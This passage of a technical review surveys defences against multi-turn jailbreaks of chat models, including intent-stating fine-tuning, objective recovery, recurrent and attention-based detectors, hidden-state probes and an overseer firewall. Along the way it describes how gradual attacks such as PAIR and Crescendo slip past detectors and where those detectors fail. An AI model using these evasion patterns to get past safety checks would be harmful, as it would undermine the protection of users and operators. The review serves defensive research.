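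These results are far worse than BIID's, even though this analyser reads the conversation history and BIID's formulas don't use it. That doesn't show that history is unhelpful, because the attacks, chat models and judges all differ. X-Teaming can also adapt after a refusal, whereas MHJ's messages are fixed. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the value of such feedback with PAIR, a single-message attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a request until another complies. Among PAIR attacks that eventually got past an input filter, only 12% did so at the first step, but 80% had done so by the fourth. An analyser therefore has to recognise the same goal in many different wordings.

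### Training the model to state the intention first

Prompting relies on the chat model's existing ability to recognise disguised intent. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2025) describes Intent-FT, a method that trains this ability with a small set of examples.

The harmful part of the training set has 100 disguised requests, each paired with a plain version. A teacher model receives both versions and writes a short explanation of how the disguised request leads to the plain one, followed by a safe reply. During training, the chat model sees only the disguised request and has to produce both the explanation and the reply, in that order.

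A model trained only on these examples might learn to find harm in every request, so Yeo and colleagues add about five harmless requests for every harmful one. The teacher writes an intention for these as well, but it doesn't label any request as safe or harmful, because a wrong label early in the answer could push the model into an unnecessary refusal. Once the model is in use, the system adds a marker after each user message that prompts the model to start its answer by stating the user's intention.

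Yeo and colleagues compared Intent-FT with Intention Analysis on 100 harmful requests. They used PAIR and an adaptive attack that adds a repeatedly adjusted ending to a prepared template. They counted an attack as successful only if a judge gave the reply the maximum harmfulness score of 10.

| Chat model | Attack | No defence | Intention Analysis | Intent-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | PAIR | 88% | 32% | 19% |
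| Llama-3.1-8B | Adaptive | 90% | 17% | 7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | PAIR | 99% | 89% | 22% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Adaptive | 99% | 92% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | PAIR | 98% | 60% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Adaptive | 63% | 48% | 0% |

Intention Analysis does much worse here than in its original tests, especially with Qwen, because the attacks are stronger and allow many attempts. Intent-FT does better in every row, but attack success rates of 40% and 49% would still be too high for most purposes.

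The training did little damage to general ability. On three reasoning tests, Llama's accuracy fell by 1.6 to 4.8 percentage points, while Qwen's stayed the same or improved. On XSTest's harmless prompts, Intent-FT made Llama and GPT-4.1-mini refuse less often than with no defence. For example, the trained model interpreted a prompt about how to "smash" an exam as asking how to do well, while some other defences led the model to refuse or to treat it as a possible attempt to cheat.

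Yeo and colleagues also took the intentions written by Intent-FT models and gave them to models without this fine-tuning, along with attacks that had previously worked. This stopped nearly all the attacks on GPT-4.1-mini and many of those on Llama, but it helped Qwen much less. The result suggests that the content of the stated intentions is useful. The experiment with random intentions did not show this for Intention Analysis. Some of the benefit could still come from the extra text making the model more cautious.

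All these tests use single instructions. The training examples teach a model to uncover a request hidden inside one message, where all the evidence of intent is present but disguised. In a gradual jailbreak, that evidence may be incomplete until a later turn, and Intent-FT's results don't show whether the training helps in that case.

### Considering several possible goals

A single stated intention leaves out the uncertainty that older goal-recognition programs tried to preserve. *Robust Critics* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, released in July 2026) keeps some of it by having a language model read the dialogue so far at each turn and write several guesses, five by default, about what the user wants. Each guess comes with an instruction for how to respond. The model is prompted to vary its guesses and include both harmless and problematic readings.

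A second, trained component, the critic, gives each hypothesis $z^{(k)}$ a score $Q(s_t, z^{(k)})$, where $s_t$ is the dialogue so far. The system then picks one hypothesis at random, with higher scores making a hypothesis more likely:

$$P(\text{pick } z^{(k)}) = \frac{\exp Q(s_t, z^{(k)})}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp Q(s_t, z^{(j)})}$$

With two hypotheses scored 1 and 0, the system would pick the higher-scoring one about 73% of the time. The chat model then writes several candidate replies based on the chosen hypothesis, and another critic helps select one.

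The critic estimates how well the conversation will go if the system acts on a hypothesis, not how likely the hypothesis is to be true. These probabilities therefore differ in meaning from the Bayesian ones for competing goals, although they look similar. The critic's training rewards safe replies, and helpful ones when the user is harmless. If helping a burglar is much worse than disappointing a hobbyist, the critic might favour the burglary hypothesis in conversation A even when burglary is improbable. That may be a sensible way to choose a reply, but it makes the chosen hypothesis a poor guide to what the user probably wants.

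A further problem with comparing the chosen hypotheses between turns is that the choice is random, so the system could pick "hobbyist" at one turn and "burglar" at the next when nothing had changed. Comparing the whole sets of hypotheses would be better, perhaps with a separate estimate of how probable each one is. Belaire and colleagues' system makes neither comparison and starts again at each turn with new hypotheses drawn from the longer dialogue.

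Belaire and colleagues had no suitable multi-turn test sets, so they had a language model play the user. They gave the model a harmful or harmless request from an existing dataset, and it worked up to the request over several turns. Because the harmless users also approach their question gradually, a defence can't succeed on this test just by treating every gradual approach as an attack.

A defence counted as successful if the chat model neither gave a harmful reply nor tried to help the attacker. With GPT-5.4-mini as the chat model, the version of the system that also takes account of the worst hypothesis raised the success rate from 45.9% to 75.5% on medical conversations. The share of harmless users who got what they needed fell slightly, from 99.0% to 96.2%. On a general set, the success rate rose from 48.3% to 71.3%, and harmless users did about as well as before. Turning on the model's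 own reasoning mode instead gave success rates of only 50.0% and 50.8% on the two sets.

Longer thinking therefore doesn't fully explain the improvement. But the improvement was measured for the whole system, including the critic that selects the reply, so it is unclear how much the competing hypotheses contribute. Simulated users' intentions may also be easier to infer than those of real users.

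### How accurate the stated intentions are

*ObjexMT* (Kim, Ha and colleagues, 2025) measured how well language models understand a user's overall objective, which the attack success rates above do not measure directly. It gave six models 2,817 multi-turn jailbreak transcripts and asked each model to recover the attacker's goal.

The transcripts come from MHJ and two parts of SafeMTData. Attack600 contains single harmful requests that an automated method has expanded into multi-turn attacks, and 1K contains dialogues meant for safety training. Each transcript comes with a one-sentence statement of the goal, which Kim and colleagues use as the correct answer.

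The model under test must write one imperative sentence stating the core harmful objective and give its confidence as a number from 0 to 1. The instructions tell it to ignore role-play and other disguises, to choose the main goal that the turns converge on if there seem to be several, and to lower its confidence if the goal is ambiguous.

#### Scoring a match

Two sentences can express the same goal in different words, so Kim and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to score how similar the model's sentence is to the correct one, from 0 to 1. A sentence that states the same core objective with some extra detail still counts as an exact match.

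Two AI safety experts labelled 300 examples together, treating exact and highly similar objectives as correct and moderately similar or dissimilar ones as incorrect. To decide what score was high enough to count as correct, Kim and colleagues then tried every threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and chose 0.66, where the judge agreed best with the experts.

At this threshold, the judge accepted 97.0% of the answers that the experts considered correct, but only 82.4% of the answers it accepted were correct according to the experts, so it somewhat overestimates accuracy. If the 300 examples are representative, a measured accuracy of 61.2% corresponds to about 52% by the experts' standard ($0.612 \times 0.824 / 0.970 \approx 0.52$). The judge, GPT-4.1, is also one of the six models tested, although it gained no obvious advantage from judging itself.

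#### Accuracy and confidence

| Model | Correct objectives | Calibration error | Wrong at confidence of 0.90 or more | Wrong at confidence of 0.95 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 61.2% | 0.259 | 29.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.3% | 0.206 | 14.9% | 6.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 59.9% | 0.279 | 32.4% | 22.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.2% | 0.362 | 41.4% | 31.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.0% | 0.384 | 37.2% | 30.3% |
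| Qwen3-235B | 47.4% | 0.417 | 47.7% | 39.7% |

The differences between the top three models are small enough to be due to chance. Accuracy depended much more on the source of the transcript than on the choice of model. Average accuracy was 80.9% on MHJ, 57.0% on 1K and 24.3% on Attack600. GPT-4.1 recovered 81.6% of the objectives in MHJ and 16.2% of those in Attack600.

Kim and colleagues attribute the low scores on Attack600 to automated obfuscation and to a weaker connection between the turns. The scores may also be low because some of these transcripts don't contain enough information to identify the goal. An automated attacker starts from a specific harmful request, but the questions it generates might fit several others equally well. In that case even a perfect analyser would often choose the wrong request, just as nobody could reliably tell conversations A and B apart after two turns.

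The calibration error in the table measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. To calculate it, Kim and colleagues sort the answers into ten bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands that contain more answers. The calibration error was about 21 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and about 42 for Qwen3-235B.

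The models' confidence was somewhat informative: every model was wrong less often at 0.95 than at 0.90, and Claude Sonnet 4's most confident answers were usually right. But the models were far too confident on the hard transcripts. Their average confidence was 0.92 on MHJ and 0.84 on Attack600, where about three in four of their answers were wrong. With most of these models, a defence that acted only on confident estimates would still act on many wrong ones.

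#### What the scores mean for a defence

Accuracy on ObjexMT is much lower than the recognition rates of over 90% that Zhang and colleagues found for most of their models, but the tasks differ. Zhang and colleagues used single messages that disguised a harmful question, and tested only whether the model noticed it. In ObjexMT, the goal is spread over several turns, and the model has to state it precisely enough to match a reference.

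To decide whether to block a request, a defence may only need to recognise the kind and severity of the harm. If an attacker wants to break into a flat and the analyser identifies the target as a car, ObjexMT could count the answer as wrong, but the defence would still have good reason to refuse. The exact wording matters more when a defence compares intentions across turns, because an analyser that outputs "flat" at one turn and "car" at the next would make the attacker's goal appear to change.

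In another respect, the test is easier than real use, because the instructions tell the model that the transcript is a jailbreak and ask for the harmful request behind it. A deployed analyser isn't given this information, and most of the conversations it processes are harmless. ObjexMT contains no harmless conversations, so it can't measure how often a model would wrongly attribute a harmful goal to an innocent user. Because every transcript is labelled a jailbreak, it also can't measure how often a model would accept an attacker's cover story without that label.

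The six models are also old, dating from around mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well recover more objectives. The figures of 47% to 61% are therefore best read as describing one generation of models. Belaire and colleagues used the more recent GPT-5.4-mini, but they measured how conversations turned out, not whether the hypotheses about the user were right. Better models would help less when a transcript fits several goals.

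Finally, ObjexMT gives the model the complete transcript, but a defence has to estimate the goal before the attack is over. Accuracy was between 80% and 91% for transcripts of seven or more turns, but between 33% and 53% for those of three or four. Differences between the datasets probably explain part of this gap, and Kim and colleagues suggest that attackers often restate their goal in later turns. If they are right, the estimate improves most when the attacker is already asking for the harmful content. Measuring how early an analyser can identify the goal would require running it on the first two turns of each conversation, then the first three, and so on.

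## Tracking intent with learned numerical representations

A defence can track a user's goal by turning each message into a list of numbers, called a vector or an embedding, and comparing turns by arithmetic. This is much faster than having a language model write statements of intent, so a chat service could do it at every turn. The difficulty is making the numbers depend on what the user is trying to do as well as on what the message is about.

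### What distance between messages measures

An embedding model, as *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) explains, converts a word, sentence or passage into a vector of fixed length, and places texts with similar meanings close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors $a$ and $b$:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

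The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

The simplest embedding counts words. Suppose one user asks "Is the lock on my door easy to pick?" and another asks the same question about "my neighbour's door". The first question has nine different words, and the second has those nine and one more, so their similarity is $9/\sqrt{9 \times 10} \approx 0.95$. Conversations A and B, about door locks, stop having the same likely purpose at roughly this point. The first user might then ask "What should I fit instead?" This continues the same harmless project but shares no words with the first question, so the similarity is 0.

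Modern embedding models learn that different words can mean the same thing, so they should handle the follow-up question better. They are less reliable when similar wording serves different purposes. In *Position*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the training data, which consists largely of paraphrases and of questions paired with relevant documents. Training on these pairs rewards models for matching topics and literal meaning. On seven datasets that test implied meaning, attitude and social or political slant, word counting averaged 62.2% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for Sentence-BERT, an older embedding model, and 75.2% for the best model.

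Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Can Your Model Tell a Negation from an Implicature?*, tested embedding models on requests to digital assistants. "I am really hungry" can hint at the same intention as "I want to order a pizza", while "I don't want to order pizza" rejects it. Four models placed the hint closer than the rejection to the original request in only 2.0% to 3.9% of cases. Newer models may do better, but *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) describes a similar problem with opinions, where cosine similarity can rank a similarly worded statement with the opposite stance above a differently worded one that agrees.

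A large distance between two turns is therefore mainly evidence of semantic drift. Further training can change what distance measures. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, adjust an embedding model so that harmful texts move closer to each other and further from harmless ones. They then sort each class into clusters and use the clusters' centres as reference points. If $d_h$ is the distance from a new text to the nearest harmful centre and $d_b$ the distance to the nearest harmless one, the score is

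$$p = \frac{\exp(-d_h/T)}{\exp(-d_h/T) + \exp(-d_b/T)}$$

where $T$ controls how sharply the score responds to the difference. With distances of 0.2 and 0.4 and $T = 0.1$, the text scores about 0.88. The extra training raised accuracy by 9.1 to 18.0 percentage points on four test sets. Distance now measures resemblance to known harmful texts, which is more useful to a defence than resemblance in topic, although it still doesn't identify the user's goal.

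### DeepContext: a memory that changes with each message

The detectors described so far score a piece of text. *DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), from the company Highflame, also keeps a numerical memory of the conversation, which it updates after each message without rereading the earlier ones.

The first component, the turn encoder, is a fine-tuned version of BERT, a small language model. BERT produces a vector for each token (a word or part of a word), and the encoder combines these into one vector $e_t$ of 1,024 numbers. It gives more weight to tokens it learned to associate with jailbreaks and similar attacks. As described, the encoder receives the user's message but not the chat model's reply.

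The second component is a gated recurrent unit, a standard kind of neural network for sequences. It combines $e_t$ with the previous memory $m_{t-1}$ in four steps:

$$u_t = \sigma(W_u e_t + U_u m_{t-1} + b_u)$$

$$\rho_t = \sigma(W_\rho e_t + U_\rho m_{t-1} + b_\rho)$$

$$\tilde{m}_t = \tanh(W e_t + U(\rho_t \odot m_{t-1}) + b)$$

$$m_t = (1 - u_t) \odot m_{t-1} + u_t \odot \tilde{m}_t$$

Training sets every $W$, $U$ and $b$. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, $\tanh$ turns it into one between −1 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

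The reset gate, $\rho_t$, controls how much of the old memory goes into the proposed new memory $\tilde{m}_t$. Where it is near 0, the proposal depends almost entirely on the current message. The update gate, $u_t$, controls how far the proposal replaces the old memory. If an entry was 0.2 and the proposal is 0.9, the new value is 0.27 with an update gate of 0.1 and 0.76 with a gate of 0.8. Each entry has its own gates, so the network can keep some information for many turns while overwriting the rest. DeepContext stacks three of these layers, each with 2,048 entries.

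In conversation A, the last request asks how to open "that one", so its vector contains nothing about the neighbour. The memory could still hold information from the previous request, which mentioned that she was away. That depends on whether the network learned in training to keep such details.

A memory that changes slowly could also weaken the signal from one blatantly harmful message. DeepContext therefore has a direct path for the current message. The final classifier receives

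$$v_t = [\,\pi(m_t)\,;\, e_t\,]$$

where $\pi$ is a learned transformation of the memory and the semicolon means that the system places the two vectors end to end. From $v_t$ the classifier calculates the probability that the conversation is harmful. If a user opens with a plainly dangerous request, $e_t$ can raise the alarm before the memory has accumulated anything.

#### Training on a harm label

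The training set has 437,058 conversations, about 20% of them malicious. It mixes human and synthetic material and includes both single-turn and multi-turn conversations, from red-teaming exercises to dialogue from film scripts. Because most examples are harmless and many are easy, training uses a loss that concentrates on the hard ones:

$$\mathcal{L} = -(1 - p)^2 \log p$$

Here $p$ is the probability the network gives the correct label. The factor $(1-p)^2$ is 0.01 when $p$ is 0.9 and 0.16 when $p$ is 0.6, so the uncertain example gets 16 times the weight.

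The network is trained only to classify conversations as harmful or harmless. It has no explicit variable for the user's goal, and its training doesn't require it to compare one intention with another or with a stated purpose. It may have learned to do something equivalent where that helped predict the label, but nobody can tell from the 2,048 numbers whether it has. Training on harm labels has an advantage over measuring drift. The harmless training conversations presumably contain many changes of subject, so the user who moves from locks to lentil soup need not raise the score.

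#### Results

The test set contains 210 multi-turn jailbreaks, 35 from each of six sources, and 800 harmless conversations. Albrethsen and colleagues report recall ($R$), precision ($P$, the share of flagged conversations that are harmful) and F1, which combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$. The table shows results for six of the ten detectors they tested.

| Detector | Recall | Precision | F1 | Time per turn |
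|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepContext | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 19 ms |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 4 ms |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 125 ms |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 317 ms |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 43 ms |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 77 ms |

DeepContext's figures imply that it caught about 174 of the 210 attacks and wrongly flagged about 28 of the 800 harmless conversations (roughly 3.5%). Some of the false alarms came from conversations in which the user had the model call software functions. Albrethsen and colleagues suggest that the encoder mistakes complicated technical instructions for malicious code.

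DeepContext's lead over the other detectors is large, but it is unclear how much of it comes from the memory, because Albrethsen and colleagues report no version without the recurrent part. They also took some test conversations from datasets they had used for training, although they kept the training and test conversations separate. This overlap in sources could have helped DeepContext more than the other detectors.

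Conversation length is another possible explanation. The attacks have a median of seven turns and the harmless conversations a median of four, and a recurrent network can easily learn to respond to the number of turns. This network can't have relied on length alone, because it also scored an F1 of 0.98 on JailbreakBench, a set of single harmful and harmless requests, though that result tests the direct path more than the memory.

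On average, DeepContext raised its first alarm after 4.24 turns. This is early for attacks with a median length of seven turns, but the average doesn't show how often the alarm came before the first harmful reply.

### Comparing all the turns at once

A recurrent network condenses earlier messages before later ones arrive, so it may lose details that turn out to matter. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues at the security company Zscaler, 2026) avoids this by keeping a vector for every message and comparing them all again for each decision.

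Their detector relies on attention, in which a network combines many vectors using weights it calculates from their contents. Ordinary attention over a long transcript takes a lot of computation because every token interacts with every other. A conversation of 24 messages with 256 tokens each has 6,144 tokens and about 37.7 million pairs. If the detector encodes each message separately, the number of pairs falls to $24 \times 256^2$, or about 1.6 million.

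Once the messages are encoded, a second network applies two kinds of attention. Self-attention relates the summary vectors of the messages to each other, so a late request can affect how the network represents an early one. Cross-attention gives the network access to the individual tokens, in case a summary has lost an important word. Unlike DeepContext, the detector also encodes the chat model's earlier replies.

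Hu and colleagues trained the detector on 98,626 conversations, about half of them jailbreaks, and tested it on 14,038 others. It had a recall of 92.1%, an F1 of 0.94 and a false positive rate of 2.8%. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest alternative they tested, had a recall of 78.3% and a false positive rate of 5.8%.

Part of this advantage probably comes from similar training and test data. Hu and colleagues generated 3,211 of the 5,856 test jailbreaks, and the training set covers the same strategies. They removed test conversations that matched training conversations at the beginning or end. This prevents direct copying, but a detector can still learn patterns typical of a generator. A general-purpose model such as Claude had no such training.

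The ablations, in which Hu and colleagues remove parts of the detector and test it again, are better evidence about how to compare turns.

| Version | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of attention | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| Self-attention between messages only | 90.8% | 5.1% |
| Cross-attention to tokens only | 78.3% | 3.0% |
| Plain average of the message vectors | 75.6% | 4.6% |

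Most of the recall comes from relating the messages to each other, and access to the tokens mainly prevents false alarms. The number of attention layers matters much less, since recall is 90.3% with a single layer.

The poor result for the plain average doesn't prove that the detector recognises a changing intention. An average dilutes one harmful message among many harmless ones, whereas attention can pick it out. In 729 of the test jailbreaks, a single adversarial message interrupts an otherwise harmless conversation, so picking out that message would be enough to detect the jailbreak.

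Hu and colleagues also found that the first three messages received about 40% of the self-attention weight in safe conversations, while in jailbreaks the weight was spread more evenly and later messages received more. They interpret this as an escalation detector that the network learned on its own. But if the jailbreaks were longer than the safe conversations, the pattern could partly reflect length, because only long conversations have late messages to receive weight. The only length requirement was a minimum of four messages.

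The detector keeps only the latest 24 messages, about 12 turns. If a user states a purpose at the start of a longer conversation, the detector no longer has that message when the decisive request arrives.

#### G-Guard: linking the things that users mention

*An attention-aware GNN-based input defender against multiturn jailbreak on LLMs* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes G-Guard, a system that represents the conversation as a graph. G-Guard extracts the people, objects and other entities in each message, makes each a node, and links related nodes to each other and to the message. It merges the graphs from successive turns, and a neural network then classifies the newest message using information passed along the links. The last request in conversation A could therefore be linked to the absent neighbour if the extraction step identifies what "that one" refers to.

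G-Guard also searches a database of short labelled requests for the one most similar to the conversation, and adds that request and its label to the graph. This raised accuracy from 0.53 to 0.76 on attacks and harmless conversations built from JailbreakBench, and from 0.80 to 0.96 on a set generated with ChatGPT. But the database draws on the same sources as the tests, so the search may sometimes have found the request from which an attack was made. Huang and colleagues also report perfect accuracy on HarmBench, but accuracy equals recall for every detector there, which suggests that the set contained only harmful examples and that a system that flagged everything would have done equally well.

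### Whether the path reveals an attack early

If each message is represented as a point, a conversation is a path through them. An attacker who has to steer towards a forbidden subject might leave a recognisable path before saying anything alarming. Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PsychoPass*, looked for such paths in 7,525 gradually escalating Crescendo attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-OSS-120B, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 7B. Of these attacks, 69.6% succeeded within the limit of eight turns.

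Ozmen and Majumdar turned the messages into vectors in two ways, with weighted word counts and with a modern embedding model. They then measured properties of each path, including its directness:

$$\eta = \frac{\|v_N - v_1\|}{\sum_{i=1}^{N-1} \|v_{i+1} - v_i\|}$$

Here $v_1, \dots, v_N$ are the message vectors. The value is 1 for a straight path and near 0 for one that wanders and returns to its starting point. Other measures captured speed, sudden jumps and long runs in one direction.

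Simple classifiers using these measures separated successful attacks from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.99. This is the probability that a randomly chosen successful attack scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one, and random guessing would give 0.5. But the result was almost entirely due to the attacks' length. Successful attacks stopped after 3.3 turns on average, while failed ones used all eight.

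Ozmen and Majumdar then compared only the first six turns of the 2,926 attacks that had lasted that long. The AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. To estimate how much of the original result came from length, they converted each AUROC into a distance $d'$ between the two groups, measured in standard deviations:

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC}), \qquad d'^2_{\text{all}} = d'^2_{\text{length}} + d'^2_{\text{shape}}$$

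$\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and the second equation assumes that length and shape are independent within each group. The distances are about 3.35 for everything together and 0.74 for shape alone, so length accounts for about 95% of the squared distance. This is a strong reason to worry about any detector, including DeepContext, that was tested on attacks longer than the harmless conversations.

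With only the first two turns, the AUROC was still 0.61. Llama Guard 4 scored 0.57 on all six turns and 0.49, about chance, on the first four. Early turns do seem to carry a weak signal of which attacks will succeed. It isn't a signal of adversarial intent, because every conversation in the study was an attack. The classifiers might have detected that the chat model was already complying, since the measures cover its replies as well as the user's messages. Testing whether early turns distinguish attackers from ordinary users would require a comparison with harmless conversations of the same length.

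The choice of vectors made little difference, though word counts did slightly better than the embedding model. Extracting the signal, whatever it is, therefore didn't require a sophisticated representation of meaning.

### Looking inside the chat model

A chat model also computes its own vectors, called hidden states, as it processes a conversation. These may contain information about purpose that ordinary embeddings lose. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on hidden states could recover an unstated communicative intent with scores of 0.71 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 for word counts. The intents were harmless, such as whether a user wants recognition or an evaluation.

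*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) looks for harmfulness in the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. It subtracts the average hidden state for 100 harmless goals from the average for 100 harmful goals on matching topics. The difference is a direction in the space of hidden states, and a new conversation scores higher the further it lies along that direction.

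They calculated one such direction from single prompts and another from the final turns of conversations. The conversations came from three attack methods, Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming, with 20 attempts per goal and up to ten turns per attempt. The harmless goals also led to multi-turn conversations, so they compared harmful conversations with harmless ones. The test used 50 harmful and 50 harmless goals, chosen to differ from those in training.

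Directions learned from single prompts still carried some information in dialogue, but they were less reliable than directions learned from conversations, especially in the model's earlier layers. The two classes became easier to separate as conversations progressed. Separation was best when the model received the full history with its turn structure, and generally worse when it received only the current message or the whole conversation packed into one message. Husieva and Alvarez conclude that multi-turn attacks don't work by hiding harmfulness from the model. That may be true by the later turns, but they acknowledge that by then the user may simply be asking for more explicit content.

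One direction may also not suit every attack. Directions learned from one attack method worked moderately well on others but pointed in rather different ways, and the direction learned from X-Teaming was nearly perpendicular to the other two. The direction for harmfulness was only weakly aligned with the one that separated successful attacks from failed ones, so recognising harmfulness didn't reliably predict whether an attack would succeed.

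### When gradients meet real conversations

Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, tested another internal signal with realistic harmless conversations. They used GradSafe, a detector made for single prompts. GradSafe pairs a prompt with the reply "Sure" and calculates the gradient, which describes how small changes to the chat model's parameters would affect its tendency to give that reply. Unsafe prompts tend to produce similar gradients, so the score is

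$$s(x) = \cos\big(\nabla \mathcal{L}(x, \text{“Sure”}),\; g_{\text{unsafe}}\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's loss on the reply and $g_{\text{unsafe}}$ is the average gradient for known unsafe prompts.

For conversations, the researchers scored a sliding window of one or more user messages and kept the highest score. They compared the 537 human jailbreaks in MHJ with two harmless sets: 183 synthetic conversations, and 2,000 real ones from WildChat with a similar distribution of lengths. With Llama 3.1 8B and a three-message window, the AUROC was 0.98 against the synthetic conversations but 0.76 against the real ones. A threshold that wrongly flagged 8.7% of the synthetic conversations flagged 90.9% of the real ones. That threshold would be useless in practice, although a few of the flags may have been justified because the WildChat sample contains some jailbreak templates.

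The results also depended heavily on the attack and the chat model. The table gives the AUROC against the WildChat conversations.

| Attacks and chat model | One message | Three messages | All user messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHJ, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Successful Crescendo, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| MHJ, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

With Llama, adding earlier messages made detection worse. Sheta and colleagues suggest that harmless messages dilute the gradient from the harmful one, but this explanation doesn't fit Qwen, where using the whole history worked best. Three attempts to correct the problem, including subtracting the harmless context's signal, did worse than the plain three-message window.

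The Crescendo results are more troubling because, at 0.31, the detector usually gave a successful attack a lower score than an ordinary conversation. The 149 attackers' messages were polite and formal, and the harmful material appeared in the chat model's replies, which this detector doesn't use. This is a problem for any method that needs one message to look suspicious. For example, *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026) describes a detector that compares each message with jailbreak examples and harmless examples and keeps the highest score from the conversation. This relies on the assumption that a gradual attacker has to send at least one recognisably adversarial message. That detector uses a different signal and may still give Crescendo's messages high scores, but the assumption is unsafe.

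Other studies conflict on whether conversation history helps detection. Albrethsen and colleagues found that three of four language models used as guards did better with the last five turns than with the whole conversation, and the fourth did equally well with both. Qiu and Li found that their detector was more accurate with accumulated user messages than with the current message alone. The attacks they tested spread a word-substitution code over several turns, so a single message may be impossible to interpret on its own. They had also set the detector's threshold using complete prompts, which resemble a full history more than they resemble a single message.

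The most plausible explanation is that conversation history helps when the detector has been trained to use it. Hu and colleagues trained theirs on whole conversations, and Husieva and Alvarez's best directions also came from conversations. GradSafe's reference came from single prompts, so joined messages were an unfamiliar kind of input. Training can't be the whole explanation, though, because a reference direction built from multi-turn examples didn't improve GradSafe in a small trial.

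### Speed and explanation

DeepContext takes 19 milliseconds per turn on a graphics processor and 474 on an ordinary processor, and its memory stays the same size however long the conversation gets. The second call in Intention Analysis added about seven seconds per query with Vicuna-7B. The hardware and tasks differ, and that call also produced the answer, but those differences don't account for such a large gap in speed. Methods that use the chat model's internals vary more in how much computation they add. Reading a hidden state adds little because the model computes it anyway, while GradSafe needs an extra backward pass through the model for every window. Both require access to the model's parameters, which customers of closed models don't have.

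A score doesn't show why the system assigned it. Suppose DeepContext wrongly gives a score of 0.9 to the user in conversation B, who wants a better lock for their own door. A reviewer can't tell from the number whether the system got the door's owner wrong, or whether the score was raised by the subject of lock-picking or the length of the conversation. If an analyser had written "wants to enter a neighbour's flat", the reviewer could compare that with the transcript and see the mistake. Attention weights can point to influential messages, and G-Guard's retrieved request shows what the conversation resembled, but neither states the goal the system inferred.

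A service could run a fast detector on every turn and call a language model only when the score is high. This would save most of the computation and give a reason for each block, but the language model would never examine the attacks that the detector missed. With DeepContext's recall of 0.83, the combined system would miss at least 17% of attacks like those in its test, however good the language model was. A lower threshold would miss fewer attacks but send more harmless conversations to the slower language model. Albrethsen and colleagues instead propose that future versions add explicit rules, which would run beside the network and leave a record that an auditor can check.

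## Comparing turns with a judge or with written rules

A designer who wants a reason for every block can compare turns explicitly in one of two ways. A language model can act as a judge, reading the transcript and answering a narrow question, such as whether the user is escalating. Alternatively, the designer can list in advance the sequences of events that count as violations and check each conversation against the list. A judge can use anything in the transcript, but its answers may be unreliable. Written rules always give the same answer for the same facts, but they cover only the facts the designer thought of.

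### Four gates, any of which can block

The Cognitive Firewall, which Guida and colleagues released in July 2026, uses a judge. It puts a separate language model, the overseer, between the user and the chat model. The overseer answers up to four questions per turn, each in its own call, and gives a label and a one-sentence reason for each. Guida and colleagues call these questions gates:

- Intent: what would a full answer give the user? The overseer first works out the literal result, so "killing" a computer process means ending a program. It labels the request unsafe only if that result is itself harmful and usable, whatever story surrounds it.
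- Context: is the user claiming a role, a permission or a change of policy to obtain a restricted answer?
- Consistency: does the transcript show escalation, drift towards a restricted objective, contradiction or a split-up task?
- Output: does the chat model's draft reply contain harmful content that someone could use?

The first three gates run before the chat model replies, and the fourth checks the draft reply before the user sees it. The consistency gate skips the first turn because there is no earlier turn to compare it with, so it can't flag a harmless opening as the start of an attack.

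If each variable below is 1 when its gate returns the dangerous label and 0 otherwise, the system blocks turn $t$ according to

$$\text{block}_t = \text{intent}_t \lor \text{context}_t \lor \text{consistency}_t \lor \text{output}_t$$

where $\lor$ means "or". Guida and colleagues chose this rule because an average can hide one strong signal. If one gate is certain of danger and three find nothing, the average is only 0.25. But the rule also combines the gates' mistakes. If each gate wrongly fired on 2% of harmless turns, independently of the others, the system would block about 7.8% of them ($1 - 0.98^4$).

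In conversation A, the intent gate might pass the last request, since a hobbyist also wants to know how to open a lock. The consistency gate has a better chance of blocking it because it receives the whole transcript, including the mention of the neighbour's absence. But it compares the turns within a single call to the overseer, without writing down an intent for each one. If the overseer treated any narrowing of the subject as escalation, it would block conversation B too.

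### How well the firewall worked

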